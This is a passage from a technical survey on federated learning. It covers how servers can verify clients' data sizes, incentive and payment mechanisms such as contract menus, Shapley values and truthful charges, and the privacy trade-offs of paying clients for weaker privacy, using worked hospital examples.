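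The estimate assumes that all clients use the same batch size, learning rate and loss, since otherwise their values of a are not comparable. Each client also calculates its own average gradient and a, so one that lies about its count could lie about these too. Most importantly, the formula measures steps, not distinct examples. With batches of 100, client A could make ten passes over its 100 patients, which would give an estimate of 1,000 and also make its update longer. Wu and colleagues tested a client that lied about its size but not one that tried to manipulate the estimate, and they report no error rate for the estimated sizes.

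A model's weights can reveal how much data it was trained on. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images someone had used to fine-tune an image model by training a small set of added parameters. Their best classifier was off by 0.36 images on average, though nobody in this study was trying to make the dataset look larger. The result also points to a privacy risk, because a client that never reports n_k may still reveal it.

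FedDua estimates each client's data size n_k from that client's individual update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. An operator therefore cannot use both, and using FedDua without secure aggregation exposes every client to gradient inversion. One solution is to process the updates in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), clients send their encrypted updates to such a TEE, where a program could also estimate the sizes before it releases the average.

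### Computing the weights under encryption

*Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for the server to calculate weights from data it cannot read. Each client uploads its whole dataset once, encrypted with a scheme that lets the server do simple arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. In each round, the server scores the client's model on a small reference dataset and the shared model on the client's encrypted data. The client decrypts its combined score and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. Its weight is its number of examples times a factor that depends on the score. The client then proves that it applied this weight to the masked model it submitted.

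This works with secure aggregation, and took about 1.2 times as long and 1.3 times as much communication as secure aggregation alone. Those figures come from logistic regression, a very simple model, and leave out the scoring, which needs more computation as the number of examples grows.

The scheme proves that the client used the assigned weight, but not that its data are genuine. Guo, Liu and colleagues assume that clients upload their real datasets because they would not know how to alter them to get a larger weight. That is doubtful for the data-size part of the weight, which a client could increase by uploading each record ten times. The server would not notice, because the encryption is random, so identical records look different once encrypted. The scheme also moves all the records off the client, which some hospitals' rules forbid even when the records are encrypted.

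### Proving the count

A client can instead commit to its dataset without uploading it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a Merkle tree, which computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each example, then hashes these together in layers until one hash is left. The client publishes only this last hash, which no longer matches the dataset if the client later changes, adds or removes an example. The client can then prove that every training batch came from the committed examples without revealing which ones. The system also commits to counters, such as the number of examples of each kind, so a client could commit to its total as well.

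Proving the training itself is slow. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of fine-tuning a language model of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 882 seconds per step for an image network. At that speed, proving client C's 60 steps (five passes in batches of 50) would take almost 15 hours per round. Proofs are more practical for small models such as logistic regression, and many hospital models are about that simple. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites a system that trained a logistic regression on 262,144 examples and proved one pass in 72 seconds, with a proof of 350 MB.

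Trusted hardware on the client is much faster. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) runs each training task in an isolated environment that signs a record of the code, the outputs and the inputs, including a hash of the dataset. By connecting the records from all rounds, an auditor can detect a client that changed its data, skipped a cleaning step or ran different code, without seeing the data. Running training this way slowed it by less than 12%. The same environment could run a program that counts the client's examples and sign the result. It has to prevent tampering but not keep data secret, so an attack that reads its memory does not break the guarantee. The full design needs changes to the chip maker's firmware, so the tests used a variant with slightly weaker guarantees.

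Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built a similar system for small devices, using Raspberry Pi computers. The system makes the loaded dataset and the batch size read-only before training, and a protected recorder signs a record of what the program does. This defends against someone who breaks into the device's software, but not against an owner who loads false data.

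Cryptographic proofs and hardware records can both work with secure aggregation, since neither requires the server to see an update. But they prove only that the client trained on the dataset it committed to. Client A could invent 900 patients who stayed 0 nights, commit to 1,000 records and train on them. Every check would pass, and the model would still settle at 1.42. The program could reject exact copies of records, but a client could get around this by changing one digit in each copy. ExclaveFL explicitly does not cover data falsified before training.

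### What a careful operator can do

The operator should first decide whether it needs n_k. If the clients are of similar size, equal weights reduce accuracy only slightly and remove the problem of misreported sizes, as long as the operator verifies identities. Equal weights are also the natural choice for phones, because nobody can inspect millions of them. Counting the examples inside a server-side TEE would not stop a phone from uploading invented text.

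If data size matters, the training program should count the data, using one unit, such as patients, and the same rules for duplicates and missing values at every client. This prevents most honest mistakes with very little extra work.

The operator should also cap the reported data sizes before training and calculate how far a client could move the result by reporting a false size up to the cap. With a cap of 600, client A can move the hospital model from 2.7 to 1.8. With a cap of 300, it can move the model only from 2.14 to 1.67, but the cap itself lowers the result from 2.7 to 2.14 even when every client is honest. If the federation uses secure aggregation, clients should prove that their weighted updates stay within a length limit.

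A federation of a few hospitals can check data sizes more thoroughly, because auditors can visit each hospital. Before training, each hospital publishes a hash of its dataset and the number of records in it. An auditor who already has permission to see patient records then picks records at random from the hashed dataset and compares them with the original files on site. If a tenth of the records were invented, a random sample of 30 would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of including none of them. The auditor can also compare the record count with the hospital's published number of operations. The records never leave the hospital, and the audit tests whether the patients exist, which no cryptographic proof can do.

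Audits are easier to target if every client tests the shared model on its own held-out data. Client C would see a loss of 3.33, compared with 0.85 if all counts were honest. That gap is a reason to check A's count first, though it doesn't prove that anyone lied, since A might really have 1,000 patients. Paying clients by reported count alone rewards lying, so the operator should use a payment rule that makes honest reporting worthwhile.

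## Rewarding participants without seeing their data

If the operator pays nothing, clients may have no reason to take part. Training uses energy, computing time and the hours staff spend preparing records, and clients lose some privacy. The benefit is a better model, which normally goes to everyone. The owner of a phone that never contributes to a keyboard model still gets the improved keyboard.

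### The free-rider problem in numbers

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) defines a client's utility as the value of the model on the client's own task, minus the cost of the data it contributes, plus any payment. A set of contributions is a Nash equilibrium if no client can raise its utility by changing only its own contribution.

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, used a game of this kind to study free-riding, which means enjoying the shared model without contributing to it. One of their formulas for accuracy, with a plausible choice of constants, gives a model trained on n examples an accuracy of

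95 − 200/√n per cent.

Suppose preparing one example costs client A the equivalent of 0.1 points of accuracy, client B 0.0192 points and client C 0.0068 points. This example ignores for now that the three hospitals have different patients. A hospital that trains alone adds examples until the next one would raise accuracy by less than it costs, so A stops at 100 examples, B at 300 and C at 600.

| Arrangement | Examples from A, B, C | Accuracy | Utility of A, B, C |
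|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100, 300, 600 | 75.0, 83.5, 86.8 | 65.0, 77.7, 82.8 |
| All share the same amounts | 100, 300, 600 | 88.7 for all | 78.7, 82.9, 84.6 |
| Sharing, at equilibrium | 0, 0, 600 | 86.8 for all | 86.8, 86.8, 82.8 |
| Accuracy shaping | 256, 672, 1,156 | 90.6 for all | 65.0, 77.7, 82.8 |

Every client gains in the second row, but the arrangement does not last. If client A withdraws its 100 examples, accuracy falls by only 0.3 points and A saves 10. Client B then gains by withdrawing too. That leaves client C, which contributes what it would have collected anyway and gains nothing from the federation. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this in general: when everyone receives the full model, only the client with the lowest cost contributes. If a task is too expensive for any client to attempt alone, the federation collects no data.

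The proof assumes that all examples are interchangeable, which is not true of the hospitals' data. If clients A and B withheld their data from the length-of-stay model, it would settle at 4 nights instead of 2.7, and the loss on A's patients would rise from 3.65 to 8. A client with unusual data therefore has a reason to contribute that isn't in the theorem, and the incentive to free-ride is strongest when clients have similar data.

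Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, accuracy shaping, ties the quality of the model a client receives to its contribution. If client i contributes no more than it would collect alone, it receives a model no better than its own data would give. Each further example earns it extra accuracy worth slightly more than the cost of preparing that example, until it has access to the full model. The last row of the table shows the equilibrium for the three hospitals. They prepare 2,085 examples in total instead of 600, and all of them receive the full model, because the threat of a worse one is enough to make them contribute.

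Clients get the same utility as when they train alone, so the whole gain from collaboration goes into accuracy, which benefits the people the model serves. That may suit a government that wants safer self-driving cars, the paper's example, but it gives hospitals little reason to join. The scheme also assumes that clients send their examples to the server and that everyone knows each client's costs. Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024) pointed out a further problem for federated learning in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*. The server sends the current model to clients in every round, so a free rider already has it by the time the server hands out a worse one.

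### Prices and menus

The simplest alternative is for the server to announce a price per example and pay each client according to its reported n_k. To keep client A's 100 examples in the game above, the price has to cover the gap between A's cost per example and the small amount that one more example adds to a pool of 1,000. This gap is 0.0968 points, so paying the same price for all 1,000 examples would cost 96.8 points. Separate prices for the three hospitals would cost only 16.7 points in total. A single high price would also make every example profitable for B and C, so they would supply as many as they could find or fabricate.

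The server cannot simply reimburse each hospital's costs, because it does not know them and every hospital would claim to be as expensive as A. In contract theory, the server instead offers a menu of contracts, and each client picks one. For example, say that preparing a record costs some hospitals €1 and others €3, and that the server wants 600 records from a cheap hospital and 100 from an expensive one. The expensive hospital needs €300 for its 100 records. A cheap hospital could take the same offer and make a profit of €200, so the offer for 600 records must leave it at least that much profit, which raises the payment from €600 to €800. The server pays the extra €200 because it does not know which hospitals are cheap. An expensive hospital would lose €1,000 on the larger offer, so it would not choose it.

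Ding, Fang and Huang, in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (2020), designed reward menus for clients that differ in their cost per example and the time they need to send an update, both of which are private. The server sets a deadline and offers a list of pairs, each matching a number of examples with a reward. It tries to minimise a combination of its payments and the model's expected error.

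The server does not need to know each client's type if it knows how many clients of each type exist. Its best menu attracts only the type with the best combination of cost and speed, and pays that type exactly its costs. Any type with lower costs must be slower, because otherwise it would be the better choice, and the deadline excludes it.

The problem is harder when the server knows only how common each type is. With five equally common types and three clients, there is a 51% chance that nobody belongs to the best type, so an offer made only to that type could leave the server without data. Ding and colleagues found that the server should instead make one offer to a group of types. The best types do not always make up this group, because its slowest and most expensive members determine what the offer costs.

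In simulations, the menus cut the server's cost by up to 73.72% compared with one uniform offer. The uniform offer was a weak baseline because it made the server wait for the slowest type and pay everyone at the rate of the most expensive one. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, the menus saved up to 45.69% with 10 local steps per round and 37.37% with 50.

Clients choosing from a menu never report their costs, but the server can roughly infer them from their choices. Ding and colleagues also assume that the server knows each client's data size, because the server uses it as an averaging weight. With secure aggregation, a menu would need one of the checks on n_k described earlier.

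### Paying for data and for less noise

Clients can also vary how much noise they add to protect themselves. Liu and Wang (2026), in *FEDBUD*, let the server buy both. Their scheme is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. In each round the server announces a total payment R. Each client then chooses a number of examples B_k and a privacy budget ε_k, and adds noise in proportion to 1/(B_k ε_k). Its share of the payment is

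log(B_k ε_k) / Σ_j log(B_j ε_j).

A larger ε_k means less noise and weaker privacy, and it raises the client's share exactly as more data would. If the three hospitals used all their examples with ε = 1, their shares would be 28%, 34% and 38%. Client A could match C's share by finding 500 more patients or by raising its ε from 1 to 6.

Each client's cost grows with the square of B_k and the square of ε_k, so each has a best response to any payment. Quadrupling R would double both B_k and ε_k if the sum of logarithms stayed the same. Liu and Wang proved that a consistent set of choices exists. In a simulation with 100 clients and CIFAR-10 photographs, the choices settled after 50 to 60 rounds at about 40 examples and ε = 20.7. With that ε, one client's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of almost a billion in a single round, so the formal guarantee offers almost no privacy.

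When Liu and Wang gave cost less weight in the server's objective, total payments rose from 38 million to 399 million units, but the model's excess loss fell by only about 1%. The server sees each client's noisy model separately, and its formula for the best payment uses every client's computing and privacy costs. The payment rule includes no check that a client used the B_k and ε_k for which it was paid.

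### Data sizes that settle without payment

In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) do not use payments. They accept that clients will choose how much data to use, and build that choice into Federated Averaging.

1. The server sends every client the current model and the list of all clients' current data sizes.
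2. Each client trains on a random subset of its data of its current size.
3. Each client works out whether a little more data would bring it more benefit than cost, and adjusts its size up or down within its own limits.
4. The server averages the models with weights based on the new sizes.

If the game is strongly monotone and has a single equilibrium, the sizes approach it at a geometric rate while the model trains. Maleki and colleagues proved bounds on both errors together, and saw the sizes settle in experiments on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10.

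The equilibrium may leave out much of the data. In one test with five clients, three used their maximum amount of data, 46,000 examples in total, and the other two used none. In a more competitive version, only two clients stayed in. A client that uses no data has a weight of zero, so the equilibrium changes the training objective as well as the amount of data. If client A dropped out of the hospital federation, the model would settle at 3.0 nights. Maleki and colleagues note that their game does not fully capture differences between clients' data.

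Clients keep their costs private, which is an advantage over menus and pricing games. But sending every client's data size to all the others discloses more than any scheme described so far. This is often unnecessary, because a client whose benefit depends only on the total amount of data needs only that total, which secure aggregation can supply.

### Better models and larger weights as rewards

Wu and colleagues list practical objections to paying clients with money. The federation may have no revenue to share, people may not agree on what a contribution is worth in dollars, and clients may leave if they have to wait until training ends to be paid. Their scheme instead rewards clients in every round through the quality of the model they receive.

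The clients first agree on a measure of contribution p, such as data size or the share of rounds joined, and on a ceiling for it. Each client has a reward rate,

min(p/ceiling, 1)^(1−κ),

where the sharing coefficient κ lies between 0 and 1. The server averages the client's own update with a random selection of the others' updates, and the reward rate determines how many. In a federation of 50 hospitals with a ceiling of 600 patients and κ = 0, a hospital the size of client A would receive the updates of 9 others, one the size of B would receive 25, and one the size of C would receive all 49.

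A side effect is that small contributors train on worse models and return worse updates, which harm everyone, including the largest contributors. Wu and colleagues therefore give every client a common reference model with a small probability q in each round. For a class of convex losses, they proved that with this change all clients approach the best model in the long run, and that larger contributors have a better guarantee at any earlier point.

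Tests with 50 simulated clients measured the share of clients that got a model at least as accurate as the one they could train alone. The scheme had the highest share, alone or tied, in 24 of 29 settings. On CIFAR-100 photographs with unequal data sizes, the smallest of six tracked clients reached 4.6% accuracy with κ = 0 and 19.2% with κ = 0.8. Setting q to 0.01 raised accuracy but weakened the correlation between clients' contributions and the quality of their models from 0.88 to 0.61. An operator has to decide how much worse a small hospital's model may be, and that hospital's patients would bear the consequences.

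The scheme also has a privacy fault. In a federation of three hospitals, client A would receive the average of its own update and one other client's, and could work out the other update by subtraction. The client that contributes least receives averages over the fewest updates, which are the easiest to invert.

A milder reward is to keep one shared model but give more weight to clients that would otherwise leave. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) puts the incentive in the averaging step in this way. Suppose each hospital has an older model with a loss of 2.5 on its own patients and will leave if the shared model does worse. Under data-size weights, client A's loss is 3.65, so it leaves. To keep A, the server has to bring the model down to 2.24 nights, which it can do by raising A's weight from 10% to 22% and lowering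 C's from 60% to 48%. This raises the average loss per patient from 1.31 to 1.41.

The weights now depend on what clients say they would accept. If client A claimed that its older model has a loss of 1, the server would have to move the shared model further towards A's patients. Clients could report these thresholds without showing the server any updates, but a threshold, like a cost, is private information.

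### Measuring what each client contributed

Many reward schemes need a number for each client's contribution. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out value, which is how much worse the model gets without that client. In the free-rider example, removing client A lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, removing B by 1.2 and removing C by 3.7. These add up to only 5.2 points, although the model's accuracy is 88.7%, because the other hospitals can replace most of what any one provides.

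The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the full amount. Imagine that the hospitals join one after another in a random order, and credit each with the improvement it brings on arrival. The Shapley value is a client's average credit over all possible orders. For K clients it is

φ_k = Σ_S [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)!/K!] × [v(S with k) − v(S)],

where S runs over all groups without client k, |S| is the number of clients in the group, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the group's data.

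| Group | Examples | Accuracy v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75.0 |
| B | 300 | 83.5 |
| C | 600 | 86.8 |
| A and B | 400 | 85.0 |
| A and C | 700 | 87.4 |
| B and C | 900 | 88.3 |
| All three | 1,000 | 88.7 |

Client A arrives first in a third of the orders and adds 75.0 points. It arrives after B alone in a sixth of them and adds 1.5, after C alone in a sixth and adds 0.6, and last in a third and adds 0.3. Its average credit is 25.5 points. The same calculation gives 30.1 for B and 33.1 for C, and the three values add up to 88.7. The shares are 29%, 34% and 37%, much closer together than the data sizes, because the first few hundred examples add the most points.

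A server could also use these shares as averaging weights, but the result depends heavily on how it measures v. In the length-of-stay example, if v is the reduction in average loss over all 1,000 patients and an untrained model predicts 0 nights, client A's share falls to 1%, because the untrained model is already right about A's patients. B gets 34% and C gets 65%. With these weights, the model would settle at 2.94, and the loss on A's patients would rise from 3.65 to 4.31. A measure that works well for dividing revenue may therefore be a poor way to decide which clients the model should fit.

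The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. It requires a model for every group of clients, which means 7 models for three clients and more than a million for 20, although researchers have found faster approximations. Several of these models come from one client's data alone, so the server sees the individual results that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

Clients can also manipulate the measurement. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, studied federations that value separate blocks of each client's data. After the real model is finished, the server has the clients retrain on many combinations of blocks but cannot check which data they use.

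Suppose only clients B and C take part, and C has divided its 600 examples into two blocks, each the size of B's single block. If everyone is honest, each block is worth 29.4 points, so C gets 58.9 and B gets 29.4. C can cheat in two ways. When the server asks it to train on one of its blocks alone, it can use both. When the server asks for one of C's blocks together with B's, C can send a spoilt update that makes B's data look useless. If the spoilt models reach only 50% accuracy, C's value rises to 72.3 and B's falls to 16.0. The cheating doesn't change the finished model, so its users would not notice it.

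In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 77% on average and its leave-one-out value by 97%. Hiding from clients which combination is being trained does not fully protect the server, because an attacker can estimate which direction of cheating will raise its value.

Their remedy, Truth-Shapley, values whole clients using only models trained on clients' complete datasets, and then divides each client's value among its blocks. A client that takes part in a retraining run then always gains from making that model as good as possible, so it has no reason to withhold data or spoil an update. The proof assumes each client believes its full dataset gives the best model.

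Truth-Shapley also changes how much honest clients receive. In the example, C would get 45.9 points instead of 58.9, because it counts as one participant rather than two blocks. C could recover the difference by registering as two hospitals, so the operator still has to verify identities.

### Charging for long updates

A payment can also discourage clients from sending false updates, without any measure of contribution. The rule in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* charges each client in proportion to the squared length of the gradient it sends, and gives it back the average charge of the others:

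payment by client k = c × (‖g_k‖² − average of ‖g_j‖² over the other clients).

The payments always sum to zero, so the server needs no budget.

A charge based on the squared length of the vector a client sends can offset what the client gains by lying. With equal weights and learning rate η, sending a vector g moves the model by −ηg/K. If the client's true gradient is h, this lowers the client's own loss by roughly (η/K) g·h. After subtracting a charge of c‖g‖², the best vector to send is g = ηh/(2cK), which equals the true gradient when c = η/(2K). The same c works for every client, and the server does not need to know anyone's gradient in advance. To this approximation, a client gains nothing by exaggerating or by inventing patients.

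The example round starts from w = 2, with equal weights, a learning rate of 0.5 and c = 0.083. The true gradients are 2 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C. Without a charge, and if the others stayed honest, each hospital would do best to multiply its gradient until the model landed on its own average. The multiples would be 6.5 for A, 6 for B and 7.5 for C. With the charge, the best multiples are 0.93, 0.86 and 1.07. They differ slightly from 1 because the model moves a noticeable distance in one step. Honest hospitals would pay 0.125 (A), −0.25 (B) and 0.125 (C), in units of loss, so B receives what the other two pay.

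The rule requires the server to know how much money a unit of loss is worth to each client. A hospital that values a unit of loss at twice what the server assumed would find it worthwhile to send roughly double its gradient. The server also has to observe the length of every client's gradient, and the weights have to be equal, so the rule would need further work to cover data-size weights. The paper derives bounds on the clients' payments and on how fast the model trains that depend on how much the clients' data differ. In its tests on three tasks, only one of three clients misreported, so the results provide little evidence about clients that cheat together.

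The charge also does not encourage contributions. Clients with unusual data pay the most, as A and C do here, although the model may need their data. A participant with no interest in the model could send zeros every round and collect money from the others.

### Which designs respect the privacy requirements

The table compares the designs with the requirements derived earlier from data minimisation and anonymous aggregation. For schemes that do not use money, the last column covers what the reward itself reveals.

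| Design | Raw data | Single updates | True n_k | Client's costs | What the reward reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per example | no | no | yes | no | the exact example count |
| Accuracy shaping | yes, as published | no | yes | yes | how much the client contributed |
| Menu of contracts | no | no | yes | roughly, through the choice | the count and a range for the cost |
| Payment for data and less noise (FEDBUD) | no | yes, with noise | yes, and ε | yes, including the cost of privacy | a mixture of data size and ε |
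| Data sizes at equilibrium | no | no | yes, and shared with all clients | no | nothing beyond the shared sizes |
| Better models for larger contributors | no | yes | if size is the measure | no | the contribution, and possibly another client's update |
| Weights that keep clients from leaving | no | no | yes, as a starting point | yes, as a threshold | which clients were about to leave |
| Shapley value and Truth-Shapley | no | yes | no | no | how useful the client's data are |
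| Charge for long updates | no | only their length | no | the value it puts on accuracy | how unusual the client's data are |

Every design fails at least one requirement. Only accuracy shaping needs raw data, and a federated version might avoid that. The designs differ most clearly in whether they need individual updates. Schemes that reward quality mostly do, while schemes that reward quantity need the true data size n_k instead.

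An operator can reduce some leaks without changing the reward rule. It can pay in broad bands of data size, so that one extra patient rarely changes the amount, and pay once at the end instead of every round. A program inside a trusted execution environment could compute Shapley values or update lengths and release only the payments, though these would still need to be coarse or noisy. Secure aggregation works easily with a flat fee, since the server needs only a list of who took part.

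### Paying people to accept weaker privacy

FEDBUD goes further than the other designs by paying clients more for adding less noise. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) likewise treats privacy in federated learning as something to trade on a large scale. Whether this is compatible with data minimisation, which limits what a system collects, is disputed because a market lets the system collect as much as it can pay for.

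The case for paying clients is that they always lose some privacy by taking part. Without payment, they get nothing in return, while the operator keeps the benefit. Having to pay for the lost privacy makes it visible and gives the operator a reason to ask for less. Clients also differ in how much privacy they want. A person who cares little about revealing their typing habits can accept ε = 8 for money, while another keeps ε = 1 and earns less. A uniform rule would serve neither of them well. If clients can refuse without penalty and the terms are clear, the choice looks like the control over one's own data that the 2024 definition of federated learning requires.

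One argument against letting people sell privacy is that the seller often does not bear the whole loss, as when a hospital sells its patients' privacy. Messages on a phone also involve other people, who have no say in the sale. People who need the money most would sell first, leaving the strongest protection to those who can afford to refuse. Few people can judge how much privacy they lose at ε = 20.7. The price someone asks can also reveal private information, since a person who demands a lot for a medical record may have a condition to hide.

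A further, technical argument against paying for weaker privacy is that the operator can often pay for more participants instead. If every client adds its own noise and the server averages the results, doubling everyone's ε reduces the noise as much as quadrupling the number of clients, so weaker privacy looks cheap by comparison. But if each client adds only a share of the noise under secure aggregation, doubling the number of clients has the same effect as doubling ε. Recruiting more clients is more practical with phones than in a federation of three hospitals.

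The objections are stronger against a price that rises with ε than against payment itself. An operator can set one noise level for everybody, strict enough to justify without reference to money, and pay only for costs that do not depend on how much a client reveals, such as electricity, staff time and record preparation. Clients who dislike the noise level can still refuse to take part. Each of the three hospitals would receive a fixed fee, its audited preparation costs paid in broad bands, and the same finished model. No hospital would receive a bonus for agreeing to expose its patients more.
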